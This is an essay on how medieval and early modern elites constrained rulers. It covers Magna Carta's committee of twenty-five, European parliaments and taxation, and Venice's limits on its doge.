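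The Philippines shows what elites have to fear from a ruler. The Lopez family owned the country's largest power company, and Fernando Lopez was vice-president to Ferdinand Marcos. After Marcos declared martial law in 1972, he jailed Fernando's nephew and forced the family to give up the company. Other businessmen prospered under Marcos as long as he favoured them.

Share prices in Indonesia reflected the value of that kind of favour. The economist Raymond Fisman found that when news broke that President Suharto was ill, shares in companies close to him fell further than shares in other companies. The result doesn't separate the value of Suharto's protection from the value of the monopolies and licences he handed out. Either way, investors expected the companies to lose some of that value once he was gone. They would have had less reason to expect this if the companies' profits had depended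 on the law rather than on him.

Civil oligarchy removes this dependence on one man's health. Winters describes a system in which no oligarch is armed or rules as an oligarch, and an impersonal state defends everyone's property. The rich no longer need to fear each other's soldiers, but they have none of their own to use against a government that stops obeying the law. Property can also be secure without much political competition. In Singapore, one of Winters's two main cases, the same party has governed since 1959.

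## Why did Magna Carta's committee of barons fail while the charter survived?

In June 1215 England's rebel barons had soldiers, castles and control of London, and King John had agreed to written limits on his power in Magna Carta. Unlike most rebels, they also had a procedure for punishing him if he broke his word. Clause 61, which historians call the security clause, gave this job to a committee of twenty-five barons. Within about three months the barons were at war with the king, and every later version of the charter left the committee out. A few of the charter's other promises are still law in England.

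### How the committee was supposed to work

In the Magna Carta Project's translation of the clause, the barons choose the committee's twenty-five members themselves. If the king or one of his officers wrongs anyone, the complaint goes to four of the twenty-five, who ask the king to put it right, or his chief minister, the justiciar, if the king is abroad. If nothing has happened after forty days, the four refer the case to the whole committee. The twenty-five, together with "the commune of the whole land", may then seize the king's castles, lands and possessions, and harm him in any other way they can, until they judge that he has made amends. They may not touch the king himself, his queen or their children. Once he has put the matter right, they must obey him as before.

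John also gave everyone in the kingdom permission to swear an oath to help the twenty-five against him, and he promised to make the unwilling swear it too. The committee was to fill its own vacancies and decide by a majority of the members present. The clause set no minimum attendance, so if only nine members came to a meeting, five could authorise an attack on the king's castles.

Much of this deals with the coordination problem. The committee's vote settles whether the king has broken a rule, and the oath publicly commits people to fight. The king's permission also makes it harder to call them traitors. Because the punishment is limited, the king keeps his crown and can recover his castles, which gives him a reason to back down.

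The barons filled the committee almost entirely with John's opponents. He had no say in who sat on it and could not appeal its verdicts. In Myerson's model, a leader accepts a court that can depose him because he needs its members to win power. John already had power, and the committee consisted largely of men who had just taken his capital.

### Twenty-five kings

For a few weeks the committee helped to govern England, and John's foreign mercenaries are supposed to have joked that the country had twenty-five kings. *A New Letter of the Twenty-Five Barons of Magna Carta* (Vincent 2015) publishes a letter that five of the committee's members sent to the sheriff and people of Kent around 19 or 20 June 1215, telling them to swear the oath before four named knights. The knights were also to attend the election of twelve others, who would investigate abuses by sheriffs and royal forest officials.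 On 27 June John ordered his sheriffs to seize the property of anyone who refused to swear, so royal officials were now punishing people for not joining a sworn association against the king.

At least three of the four knights held land from Stephen Langton, the archbishop of Canterbury, who had helped negotiate the peace. Vincent takes this as evidence that Langton favoured the barons. The historian David Carpenter points out that two of the knights were barons in their own right, so they may not have been acting for the archbishop.

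The barons also kept London. Under a separate treaty they would hold the city until 15 August, while Langton held the Tower, and John would get both back if he had carried out his promises by then. Holding London gave the barons leverage over John, but they would lose it by returning the city, and he would gain little by complying if they kept it. In July they warned one of their number, William d'Aubigny, that the city was in danger and summoned him to a tournament nearby.

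The worst disputes were about property. The charter required John to return lands and castles he had taken without lawful judgment, and it sent contested cases to the twenty-five barons, who were therefore judging claims brought by their own allies. Their verdicts also had little effect without an army to enforce them. They awarded Knaresborough Castle in Yorkshire to Nicholas de Stuteville, but on 30 September three of them were still ordering its keeper, Brian de Lisle, to hand it over, and threatening his lands and his person if he refused. They also told the man in charge of Yorkshire to have the county help de Stuteville recover the castle.

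Neither side gave the procedure much chance to work. According to The Past's *Battle for Magna Carta*, John began stockpiling valuables in his western castles around 23 June and sent for a foreign captain whom the charter had banned. Some barons stayed in arms, attacked royal messengers and ravaged royal manors. Talks at Oxford collapsed on 23 July, and both sides prepared for war. Even if a complaint had been made on 15 June, the date of the charter, its forty days would not have ended until 25 July, two days after the talks collapsed.

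### From the pope's annulment to the charter of 1217

In the last sentence of the security clause, John promised not to obtain anything from anyone that would cancel the charter. He then asked Pope Innocent III to cancel it. John had made England a papal fief in 1213, so Innocent could claim to be his overlord. On 24 August 1215, Innocent annulled the charter on the ground that the barons had extorted it.

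The rebels then stopped trying to correct John under clause 61 and tried to replace him, offering the crown to Louis, the heir to the French throne. John died in October 1216 and left the war to his nine-year-old son, Henry III. The men governing for Henry soon reissued the charter without the committee, the clauses on restoring property, or the rule that the king needed consent for certain taxes. William Marshal, the boy's guardian, and Guala Bicchieri, the pope's representative in England, sealed this version little more than a year after a pope had annulled the original.

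The 1216 reissue of the charter was a bid to win the rebels back, and at first it failed. The royalists won a decisive battle at Lincoln on 20 May 1217. The Henry III Fine Rolls Project's *Fine of the Month* (2007) lists six of the twenty-five barons among the leading rebels with land in Lincolnshire and the neighbouring northern counties. Facing defeat, the rebels accepted a slightly revised charter and a separate Charter of the Forest later that year. The peace gave them back the lands they had held when the war began, which was much easier to settle than what John had taken unjustly before the war.

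### A tax in exchange for a charter

In 1224 Louis, by now king of France, invaded the remaining English lands there. Henry needed an army, and in 1225 his leading subjects agreed to a tax to pay for one if he reissued both charters under his own seal. The tax took a fifteenth of the value of people's movable goods, such as grain and livestock. It raised about £40,000, well above the Crown's ordinary yearly income. Henry declared that he was acting of his own free will, which made it harder for a future pope to annul the charter as an earlier pope had annulled John's. Langton and the other bishops excommunicated anyone who broke the charter.

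This gave the barons more leverage over Henry than holding London had given them over John. A king who fights wars will need money again, and refusing to pay a new tax is much less dangerous than attacking a royal castle. In 1237 Henry confirmed the charters again and received another tax. His subjects then refused him any more taxes of this kind until 1270. As in Myerson's model, Henry had more reason to keep his promises when he expected to need the same people again.

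Barons could still resort to force. In 1233 Henry took a manor from a knight named Gilbert Basset without a court judgment. William Marshal's son Richard rebelled in support of Basset, but few other great lords joined him, and he died of his wounds in 1234. The bishops threatened the king with excommunication, and Henry dismissed the ministers they blamed. His own court then returned the manor to Basset. The charter's promise of lawful judgment was upheld without a committee, but mainly because the bishops put pressure on the king when most barons had not.

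### Two explanations for the charter's survival

Leeson and Suarez argue that a charter can hold only if it meets three conditions. Its limits must be public and clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach. Both the ruler and the people who bargain with him must gain by keeping it. It must also benefit every group whose help a revolt would need. They think the 1215 charter met the last condition, because it included promises to barons, clergy, knights and towns, but failed the other two. It required John to abolish "evil customs" in the forests and return property taken "unjustly" without defining either term, and it gave him little except a pause in the rebellion. The reissues removed the committee and the property clauses, and the Charter of the Forest set out detailed rules. The bargain of 1225 paid for Henry's army.

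They add that few people in 1215 knew what the charter contained, because copies reached only a few communities. The Kent letter suggests that the barons and the king at least tried to publicise it. The committee sent knights to collect oaths, and John had told his sheriffs to have the charter read aloud, though nobody knows how many people heard it.

Magna Carta could hardly have proved this account wrong. The charter of 1225 still promised that no free man would be imprisoned except by the judgment of his peers or "the law of the land", a phrase that left plenty to argue about. If that charter had collapsed, Leeson and Suarez could have blamed the ambiguity. If John had kept his word in 1215, they could have said that both sides benefited, since he stayed on the throne and was due to get London back. The main evidence that he gained too little is that he broke the agreement.

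They also cite the barons' coercion of John as a reason the first charter failed. But the rebels accepted the 1217 charter because they were losing a war, and that charter lasted. An agreement's survival seems to depend more on whether each side wants to keep it afterwards than on whether both entered it freely.

The claim that no king would willingly live with a clause like 61 is easier to test than the rest of the account. Hungary offers a rough comparison. Its Golden Bull of 1222 gave nobles and bishops the right to resist a king who broke it, and they would not be guilty of treason for doing so. A reissue in 1231 dropped that right, but King Louis I restored it in 1351, and it remained law until 1687. Perhaps a king can tolerate a general right to resist more easily than a standing committee controlled by his enemies.

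Another weakness of Leeson and Suarez's comparison of the charters is that too much else changed between 1215 and 1225. They consider whether the reissues lasted because Marshal, a great lord himself, favoured the nobles, but reject this because his version took away some of what the nobles had won. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that many barons hated John in particular, and he was dead by the time of the reissues.

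In *Magna Carta revisited*, Rajagopalan (2016) asks why the charter lasted for centuries without the one clause designed to enforce it. Clause 40, a bare promise not to sell, deny or delay justice, has survived. Rajagopalan thinks having several centres of power with opposing interests matters more than whether a constitution lays down an enforcement procedure. This fits 1225 well, when the king needed money, the bishops could excommunicate him, and the barons included men from both sides of the civil war. In 1215, by contrast, a single faction controlled the committee.

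However, England already had many opposing interests in 1215, including the king, the barons, the archbishop, the pope and London. Unless the explanation specifies which arrangements of interests produce restraint and which produce war, it is as easy to fit to a known outcome as Leeson and Suarez's conditions. The two accounts are also compatible, since a king surrounded by groups he needs has more to gain by keeping his promises.

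### Which barons joined the revolt?

Both explanations assume that enough barons would fight if the king broke his word. Desierto, Hall and Koyama (2023), in *Magna Carta*, model the charter as a bargain between the king's loyal barons and a rebel coalition. They expect such a bargain when the king takes a great deal from his barons, the barons share the benefits of his rule fairly equally, and they can withdraw large resources from him. Under those conditions, even the baron who benefits most has reason to lead a revolt.

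To test the model, Desierto and Koyama collected data on all the barons in England in 1215, including their lands and family connections. They measured non-appropriable resources by counting the castles that each baron's rebel relatives held. They report that barons whose rebel relatives held more castles were more likely to rebel themselves, and that this result held across a range of statistical specifications. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) gives the direction of this relationship but not its size.

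The finding fits the theory, but castles may not be why barons rebelled. A baron with many rebel relatives will usually have many rebel castles in his network, even if he joined because his cousins pressed him to. John may have mistreated the whole family, or they may all have lived in the north, where opposition to him was strong. A baron's own decision to rebel may also have helped bring his relatives and their castles onto the rebel side. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing barons with similar grievances and the same number of rebel relatives, but whose rebel relatives held different numbers of castles.

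We also can't tell from a single revolt whether equality among barons makes a charter more likely, because all the barons in 1215 lived under the same distribution of royal favour. A later version of the study covers barons from 1200 to 1270, a period that includes the next major attempt to put a king under a committee (abstract reproduced in Ernst 2024, *Desierto et al. on the Political Economy of Magna Carta*).

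### The second committee

In 1258, when Henry III was deep in debt over a scheme to make his younger son king of Sicily, a group of great lords came to him armed and demanded reform. Henry and the barons each named twelve men to a panel, which led to a new council of fifteen. Under the Provisions of Oxford, the council supervised the king's ministers and took control of his castles. Magna Carta's committee of twenty-five barons was meant to wait for a complaint and then punish the king. The council of fifteen governed alongside him every day, so it could stop an abuse before it happened, but it also left him with less power.

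Henry had some say in choosing this committee but still wanted to be rid of it. In 1261 he got the pope's permission to break his oath to observe the Provisions. War followed in 1264, and the rebel leader, Simon de Montfort, captured the king at the battle of Lewes and ruled in his name.

De Montfort's allies then faced the problem from the purge model, in which a partner strong enough to defeat the ruler may be too strong for everyone else. Gilbert de Clare, the young earl of Gloucester, had fought beside de Montfort at Lewes. He grew alarmed as power and castles went to de Montfort and his sons, and in 1265 he changed sides. A royal army killed de Montfort at Evesham that August.

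The Statute of Marlborough of 1267 kept many of the barons' legal reforms and ordered everyone to observe Magna Carta, but the council disappeared. For the second time in the century, a king had fought to escape a committee of barons but accepted many of the rules that went with it. This supports Leeson and Suarez's view that a king loses too much by accepting such a committee, although Henry, like John, had accepted his committee under armed pressure.

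### Barons who removed kings

Thirteenth-century rebels could usually hope to survive defeat. Koyama explains that feudal custom let a lord formally withdraw his loyalty and fight the king without committing treason. No English earl was executed for open rebellion between 1076 and 1306, and defeated rebels could often return to the king's side. This made resistance less risky for barons. It also made concessions less risky for kings, because rebels usually wanted to correct the king rather than kill him.

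The custom broke down in the fourteenth century. Edward II had his cousin, the earl of Lancaster, beheaded after a failed rebellion in 1322. Five years later Edward's opponents forced him off the throne, and he died in captivity, probably murdered. Koyama counts four more kings who were violently deposed: Richard II, Henry VI, Edward IV and Richard III. The pattern resembles Egorov and Sonin's second model, in which rivals who begin executing each other find it hard to stop.

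These depositions show that English elites could punish a king, but only some depositions had much to do with enforcing limits on royal power. The men who removed Edward II and Richard II accused them of misgovernment, and the charges against Richard in 1399 included treating his subjects' property as his own. Henry VI, Edward IV and Richard III lost their thrones to rival claimants in the Wars of the Roses, though Edward regained his within months.

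According to Koyama, the number of lords also fell between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries, while a few magnates became extraordinarily rich. Civil war then destroyed many leading families, and the Tudor kings curbed the survivors' private armies. By the sixteenth century Magna Carta seemed to matter less, because the lords could no longer fight the Crown on their own. In 1628 the lawyer Edward Coke and his allies invoked it against Charles I in the House of Commons, which Charles needed to vote him money.

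## Why did assemblies of nobles and towns last in some kingdoms and fade in others?

Charles I soon tired of asking the Commons for money, and from 1629 he governed for eleven years without a Parliament. He lived on payments he claimed needed no consent, such as a levy for warships that he extended from the coast to the whole country. He then tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland. In August 1640 a Scottish army beat his at Newburn and occupied the north-east of England. Within weeks he had to summon a Parliament, and he needed its money too badly to dismiss it. French kings had more success, governing without the Estates General, the assembly for the whole kingdom, from 1615 to 1789.

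### What a king got from an assembly

A medieval king could tax the people on his own estates, but most of his subjects lived on land he had granted to lords, and only those lords could tax them. Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker (2012), in *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789*, trace assemblies back to this arrangement. A king who needed extra money for a war had to call his lords and bishops together and ask for it. From the eleventh century, many towns also won the right to govern themselves. These towns, called communes, collected their own taxes and had merchants with cash to lend, so kings began to invite them too.

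The first meeting that van Zanden and colleagues count as a parliament took place in León, in northern Spain, in 1188. Alfonso IX had just become king and wanted support. He called the bishops, the nobles and elected citizens of the towns, and promised not to make war or peace without their advice. The towns also paid him to stop debasing the coinage, a hidden tax that let him mint more coins from the same silver. Their payment covered seven years, so he then had to negotiate with them again.

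Kings needed nobles and towns to collect taxes as well as consent to them. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2023) point out in *Window of Opportunity* that a lord or town could deprive a king of money just by collecting slowly, and that he had no officials to catch them. A popular Spanish maxim held that nobody should dispute the legality of the king's commands, but anyone could delay them indefinitely. It was therefore easier for a king to get everyone's agreement beforehand.

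Cox and colleagues studied 44 European monarchies and found that none added townsmen to its council of nobles before it had a self-governing town, or commune. Once a kingdom had a commune, it was more likely to found such an assembly if it fought more often. A kingdom that averaged one conflict a year for 25 years was 5.6 percentage points more likely to found one in any given year than a kingdom that never fought. If the peaceful kingdom had no chance of founding one, the warring kingdom had about a 76% chance over the 25 years. Cox and colleagues do not claim to have shown that war was the cause. Kingdoms with earlier communes did not found assemblies much earlier. The median founding date was 1315 for kingdoms that got their first commune in the eleventh century, only eleven years earlier than for those that got theirs in the twelfth.

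### Rulers who already had tax collectors

Chinese emperors also fought wars and ruled over rich merchants, but they never called the merchants to a parliament. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage argues that it matters whether a ruler had consultation or tax officials first. Many early rulers governed with councils because they didn't know what their subjects produced and had no officials to find out. A ruler who gets a bureaucracy before consultation is well established can learn this from his officials, and he stops consulting. If the assembly is well established before the officials arrive, as in England, the two can grow together.

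After the western Roman empire fell, European kings had no tax service like Rome's for centuries. China's first emperor sent appointed officials to govern his provinces in 221 BC. Later dynasties chose officials by examination and taxed a far larger share of the economy than any European king could around 1300. Cox and colleagues explain that Chinese emperors didn't need to bring merchants into their councils to fund a war, because their own officials already collected the money. AI systems that could assess and collect taxes might also let a modern ruler raise money without sharing power in this way.

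The Islamic caliphates fit the theory less neatly. The Quran praises consultation, and a council of six men chose the third caliph in 644. But in the 630s Muslim armies had conquered Iraq from the Persian empire and taken over its land registers and tax clerks. Later caliphs had a large income that did not depend on the consent of the Arab tribes, and they passed the throne to their relatives. Consultation came before the bureaucracy, but only by a few years. Stasavage's theory can allow for this if consultation needs time to become established, but it is hard to say in advance how much time.

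### How often the assemblies met

No medieval European king started with a tax service like China's, yet their assemblies fared very differently. Van Zanden and colleagues counted the number of years in each century that an assembly met, giving a score from 0 (never) to 100 (every year). They scored 32 assemblies, counting only those that included townsmen as well as nobles and clergy.

| | 13th century | 14th | 15th | 16th | 17th | 18th |
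|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 6 | 78 | 67 | 59 | 73 | 100 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Castile and León | 30 | 59 | 52 | 66 | 48 | 7 |
| France | 4 | 8 | 19 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The average for all 32 peaked at 36 in the sixteenth century and fell to 24 by the eighteenth.

These scores need care because an assembly can meet often without having much power. After the revolt against Spain in the 1570s, the Dutch Estates General met every year because it had become the government and no longer served as a check on a ruler. The French score leaves out regional assemblies, some of which kept meeting long after the national one had stopped. Poland's parliament of nobles, the Sejm, was still very powerful in the seventeenth century, but Poland scores 0 for that period, presumably because its towns no longer had a real voice in the Sejm.

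English records show that kings wanted Parliament most early in their reigns. Between 1307 and 1508, it sat for 40 to 100 days a year early in a reign, but for fewer than 30 days a year once a king had ruled for fifteen years. Every king called a Parliament in his first year, but in years 15 to 22 the chance that he would not call one was about 50%. New kings wanted taxes and public support for their claim to the throne. Parliament often granted a new king certain taxes for life, which gave him one less reason to call it again.

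### What a lost battle did

Charles I's defeat at Newburn fits a pattern that De Magalhaes and Giovannoni (2022) describe in *War and the Rise of Parliaments*. They recorded whether England, France, Castile and Portugal held a parliament in each year from 1350 to 1700, and they classified 337 battles by place and result. The baseline chance of a parliament in a given year was 34%, and a defeat at home or in a neighbouring country raised it by about 29 percentage points. A victory there made no difference.

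De Magalhaes and Giovannoni argue that kings chose the wars, and the people with money did not always share their aims. A king who asked for help had to offer something in return, so he put off asking until he was losing.

Kings who lost might have differed from kings who won in other ways, so the researchers also compared 33 defeats with 42 victories in England and France. They argue that neither side could usually have predicted who would win, so the outcome was close to random. Parliaments were more common in the year after a defeat than in the year after a victory, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and had disappeared by the second year.

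A defeat could make a king negotiate, but it didn't ensure that he would continue. In 1356 the English captured the king of France at Poitiers. At the Estates General that followed, the merchants' leader Étienne Marcel offered an army of 30,000 men if the Crown would make no decisions without a council that included men like him. His opponents in Paris killed him in 1358, and the Estates General never won a regular place in government.

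### Did strong kings make strong assemblies?

Deborah Boucoyannis argues in *Kings as Judges* (2021) that parliaments lasted where the king was strong enough to make the most powerful people in the country attend, serve him and pay taxes. This contradicts the intuition that weak kings should have had strong assemblies because a king who cannot give orders has to bargain.

Boucoyannis finds that kings asked for taxes too rarely and irregularly to keep an institution going. Parliament got more regular business from justice, because it was the main place to bring a petition. English nobles had to attend, particularly for its work as a court. She notes that French nobles should have had much the same reasons to attend, but they never became regularly involved.

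Taxing the nobles then gave them a reason of their own to attend. A lord who has to pay wants to be there when the amount is set, and he prefers that everyone else pays too. *Kings as Judges* presents evidence that English nobles were taxed relatively heavily, whereas the French Estates General declined as nobles secured their tax privileges. In about 1440 the French king introduced the taille, a direct tax that his own officials managed and the Estates did not vote on. Most nobles were exempt. In the two-baron game, this exemption would be the bribe the king gives one baron not to resist while he robs the other.

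Comparing England with France provides good evidence for Boucoyannis's account over Stasavage's. Both kingdoms lacked a central tax service in the thirteenth century, so Stasavage's theory predicts an assembly in both, but it does not explain why only England's lasted. English kings had judges who toured the counties and sheriffs who answered to them, while French kings had little authority far from Paris. If a weak administration were all that mattered, the French assembly should have been the stronger one.

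The timing of parliaments seems to fit the bargaining view better, since kings called them when they were new to the throne or losing a war. But French kings also called the Estates General after defeats, and it still faded. A king's weakness may therefore explain when he called an assembly but not why some assemblies lasted.

Strong parliaments could also be a cause of heavy taxes on nobles, who may pay more because a parliament lets them influence how the king spends the money. Van Zanden and colleagues cite estimates by the economist Mark Dincecco that parliamentary control raised a government's revenue per head by about 60%. If that is right, heavy taxes on English nobles were partly a result of Parliament's strength. The Dutch are another difficulty for Boucoyannis, because their assembly was most active after they had thrown off their king.

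I think the two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. English kings were strong enough to make elites take part in government, but they still needed those elites to do the work. Most of the people they compelled to serve were unpaid local landowners, who assessed taxes, sat on juries and ran the counties. A king could order a knight to value his neighbours' grain, but he had no salaried official to send if the knight did it badly.

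### Castile and American silver

Castile shows what can happen when a king has income that no assembly has to approve. In the sixteenth century its kings began receiving large amounts of silver and gold from the Americas. Van Zanden and colleagues compare this with the effect of oil on some modern governments. In their account, the silver reduced the king's need for taxes and let him gradually do without the Castilian assembly, the Cortes. They give a similar explanation for Denmark, whose king collected a toll from ships entering the Baltic and abolished his assembly in 1660. The economic historians Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth also argue that silver harmed Spain's political institutions.

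The Castilian Cortes kept meeting often after American silver arrived, so the dates do not fit well with the idea that silver let kings rule without it. The Cortes met in 66 years of the sixteenth century, more than in any other century, and in 48 years of the seventeenth. De Magalhaes and Giovannoni likewise find no drop after 1500. Even in the late sixteenth century, when the silver fleets brought in the most, the king's share of the treasure made up only about a quarter of his revenue by common estimates, and Castilian taxpayers supplied most of the rest. After the Armada failed in 1588, Philip II had to ask the Cortes for a new tax on food and drink, the *millones*, and the Cortes attached conditions to it. Alejandra Irigoin and Regina Grafe argue in *Bargaining for Absolutism* (2008) that Spanish kings went on ruling by negotiation with towns and provinces long after the silver arrived.

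Silver helped the king more than its share of his revenue suggests, because bankers lent to him in expectation of the next fleet. We also cannot tell from the number of meetings how much more power the Cortes might have won from a king without silver. So silver probably weakened the Cortes's bargaining position, but I doubt that it explains why the Cortes stopped meeting.

The Cortes had already lost its nobles when the Spanish found silver at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, in 1545. In 1538 Charles V had asked for a tax on food that nobles would have had to pay. They refused, and he stopped summoning them, which left a small number of towns to deal with the king alone. This fits Boucoyannis's argument about taxing nobles.

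In the 1660s the Crown found that it could renew the *millones* by asking each town separately, and stopped calling the Cortes to vote on taxes. It still needed the towns' consent, at least in form, but like the ruler in Myerson's model who deals with each captain alone, it no longer had to face them all together.

### A written right to rebel

Nobles in Hungary and Aragon tried to protect themselves with more than control over taxes. Hungary's Golden Bull gave nobles the right to resist, together or individually, a king who broke it. But it did not specify who would decide whether he had broken it, and it did not oblige anyone else to join in. Magna Carta's committee was meant to fill that gap. Hungarian rebels still cited the right against their Habsburg kings. The Hungarian assembly gave it up in 1687, a year after the Habsburg army captured Buda from the Ottomans, when the king had far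 more soldiers in the country than the nobles did.

The nobles and towns of Aragon went further. In 1283 they formed a sworn league, the Union, against Peter III, who had taken Sicily without consulting them and now faced a war with France. He granted them a General Privilege that confirmed their liberties. Four years later his son Alfonso III promised to call the Cortes every year and to hand over sixteen castles as security. He also agreed that they could choose another king if he punished members of the Union without a proper judgment.

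In 1348 Peter IV defeated the Union in battle and revoked Alfonso's concessions. But he kept the General Privilege, and the Cortes of Aragon went on meeting and voting taxes. English kings had similarly got rid of the barons' committee but kept Magna Carta.

### Why needing money lasted longer than needing soldiers

Kings depended on their nobles' soldiers only until they could pay for their own. In *Adam Smith and the Role of the Towns in Feudal Europe*, Koyama (2026) models how towns could hasten this change. A king allies with rich towns against his nobles, and trade then weakens the nobles further because they spend their money on luxuries instead of armed men. Once the nobles are no longer a danger, the king needs the towns less and can start to rule without either. Where towns were too weak to be useful, as in much of eastern Europe, kings allied with the nobles instead, which kept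 the towns weak.

A king's need for money kept him dependent on an assembly for longer, provided that he had to ask for it repeatedly and had to ask everyone at once. The French taille met neither condition, and the Castilian *millones* stopped meeting the second. The English king had granted a charter in return for a tax in 1225, but one payment could not keep a king dependent for long.

The English Parliament made the same mistake in 1685, when it granted James II the customs duties for life, which helped him keep a larger army. It was more careful with William and Mary, who were at war with France and needed a great deal of money. In 1690 it gave them the customs for only four years. It had also begun to pass the law that let officers punish mutiny for only a short term each time, usually about a year. Parliament has met every year since 1689.

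## How did Venice's nobles keep their doge bound for centuries?

Venice's head of state, the doge, depended on the city's nobles for almost everything, whereas English kings needed Parliament mainly for money. The doge held office for life and appeared in public like a monarch, but by about 1200 he could do very little without the agreement of councillors chosen by other nobles. His office continued to weaken over the next six centuries.

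### How the doge lost his powers

Early doges had much more freedom than later ones. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that every doge who ruled between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge from that period. Most came from three dynasties. One of the last of these doges, Otto Orseolo, made one brother head of the Venetian church and another a bishop. In 1026 he blocked a rival family's candidate for a church post, and a revolt drove him into exile. From 1032, when a silk merchant named Domenico Flabanico became doge, doges could no longer name their successors and had to follow the rulings of two judges.

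Puga and Trefler think trade made this possible. In the 960s the Byzantine empire regained control of the eastern Mediterranean sea routes, and many more Venetians grew rich. A document issued by the doge in 960 has 65 endorsers, and one from 982 has 128. Three such documents survive from these decades, and on average more than half of their legible names came from families that no earlier Venetian document mentions.

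In 1171 the Byzantine emperor seized about 10,000 Venetians living in his empire. Doge Vitale Michiel II sent a fleet to free them, but it failed, and in 1172 a mob killed him. The leading merchant families used the vacancy to set up the Great Council, an elected assembly that later chose the state's main officials and, from 1268, the doge.

### What each part of the system prevented

Every new doge swore a public oath that listed what he could not do. He could not take state property or preside over cases against himself. From at least 1193 he could not correspond on his own with foreign princes, who might have become his allies against the nobles. When a doge died, the nobles could add to the oath before his successor took office. From 1229 a committee of five drafted the changes, and the last doge's oath ran to 301 pages. A sitting doge might have fought a new restriction, but his successor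 had to swear to it to take office.

Six councillors had to agree to the doge's important decisions. They served for a year or less and could not serve again immediately, so a doge who bribed one of them bought only a few months of help. Most other offices also had short terms. The doge served for life, but the nobles usually chose old men. Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon (2020), in *Long live the doge?*, describe a candidate's life expectancy as an informal term limit. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculate that doges elected after 1268 served for just under seven years on average, compared with more than eleven for earlier doges. A law of 1473 also kept a doge's sons and grandsons out of every council except the Great Council, to stop him from building a dynasty.

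The Great Council had hundreds of members and could not investigate a plot quickly or secretly. After an armed revolt in 1310, the nobles gave this work to a new Council of Ten, which soon had its own police. In 1457 the Ten forced Doge Francesco Foscari to resign after 34 years in office. A body this powerful could have taken over the state, but its members came to serve for only a year at a time, and the Great Council could reduce its power, as it did in 1582 by refusing to elect the extra nobles who had been sitting with the Ten.

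A doge could still enrich his family and hope to die before anyone dared to complain. From 1501, three inquisitors examined each doge's conduct after his death and could make his heirs pay for his misconduct. The heirs of Leonardo Loredan, who died in 1521, had to pay a fine.

### Ten rounds to elect a doge

From 1268, the nobles chose their doge through alternating rounds of drawing lots and voting. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019) describes the rounds.

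| Round | What happened | Votes needed for each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lot picked 30 members of the Great Council aged thirty or over | – |
| 2 | A lot reduced the 30 to 9 | – |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | A lot reduced the 40 to 12 | – |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | A lot reduced the 25 to 9 | – |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | A lot reduced the 45 to 11 | – |
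| 9 | The 11 elected 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The 41 elected the doge | 25 of 41 |

No family could have two members on the same committee, and nobody could vote on a relative. The electors stayed locked in a wing of the doge's palace, with the windows boarded up, until they had finished. Campaigning was a crime. In the fourteenth century the election took four days on average, but in 1618 it took thirty.

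The nobles drew lots twice in a row to pick nine people, although one draw could have picked them directly. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect a practical reason. The nobles drew balls from an urn, and 480 balls are much harder to mix properly than 30.

### What a briber was up against

If the whole Great Council had voted directly, a few members switching sides could have decided a close election, which would have made them worth bribing. Molinari (2018) argues that choosing electors by lot reduces this problem. Nobody knew who the final 41 electors would be, so a candidate trying to buy the result had to bribe a large part of the council in advance.

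Mowbray and Gollmann modelled the doge's election with two factions, each backing one candidate, and nobody changing sides. A faction with enough votes on a committee fills the next committee with its own members. If neither has enough, they divide the seats roughly in proportion to their numbers.

The outcome depends most on the nine people left after the second lot. A faction that has at least 43 members in the Great Council and wins seven of these nine places can fill the committee of forty by itself, and it can then elect the doge however the later lots fall. When both factions are that large, one with two places or fewer is certain to lose. A faction's chance of electing the doge is about 20% with three places, 39% with four, 61% with five and 80% with six.

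By these figures, a faction with a third of a large council would win about 23% of the time, though it would always lose under simple majority voting. A faction with 60% of the council would win only about 67% of the time. A briber would need about 77% of the council to be 90% sure of getting his candidate elected.

The high voting thresholds also forced factions to negotiate. Any three of the nine could block a nomination that needed seven votes. In a council of 480, if the smaller of two factions had at least 138 members, or 29%, the two would probably have to bargain at some point. Mowbray and Gollmann suppose that a winning doge divides a fixed reward among his supporters. Under simple majority voting, the most profitable faction to join has just over half of the council, because a larger one would split the reward further. Under the Venetian procedure, the most profitable faction has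 357 members, about three quarters of the council, so a candidate's supporters had reason to welcome others.

### Where the procedure was weak

The lots also gave small corrupt factions a chance. A faction with about 23% of the council could win one election in ten, so the procedure guarded better against bribers who wanted a sure win than against those willing to gamble.

The draw also depended on the honesty of whoever drew the lots. At first this was a noble, but from 1328 it was the first boy the doge's youngest councillor saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and placed him where the councillor would see him first.

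The final electors could also trick each other. Francesco Foscari got 17 of the 41 votes in the ninth ballot of 1423 and 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly been voting for a man nobody wanted, so that others would vote for Foscari as a harmless protest. They then switched to Foscari in the tenth ballot.

Much of the election's complexity added little protection. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-round version that gives almost the same results. They suggest that the long ritual was partly theatre, in which the nobles showed one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the winner. Their percentages don't describe real elections, because real nobles changed sides and the model ignores the rule against two relatives on a committee.

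The procedure didn't open the office to everyone, either. The 75 doges elected under it had only 44 surnames, and 70 came from families that already sat in the Great Council in 1297. But a doge followed a relative only twice, and both times they were brothers. The lots may have had little to do with this, because doges had lost the power to name a successor more than two centuries earlier.

### Ships, hired captains and two executions

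A doge with his own army could have broken all of these rules. Venice's main force was its fleet, which the nobles put under a commander elected for a particular war or season. When his command ended, he became an ordinary noble again. On the Italian mainland, where Venice conquered a large territory in the early fifteenth century, it hired professional captains for limited periods, and they brought their own soldiers. Noble commissioners travelled with the army, handled its pay and reported home.

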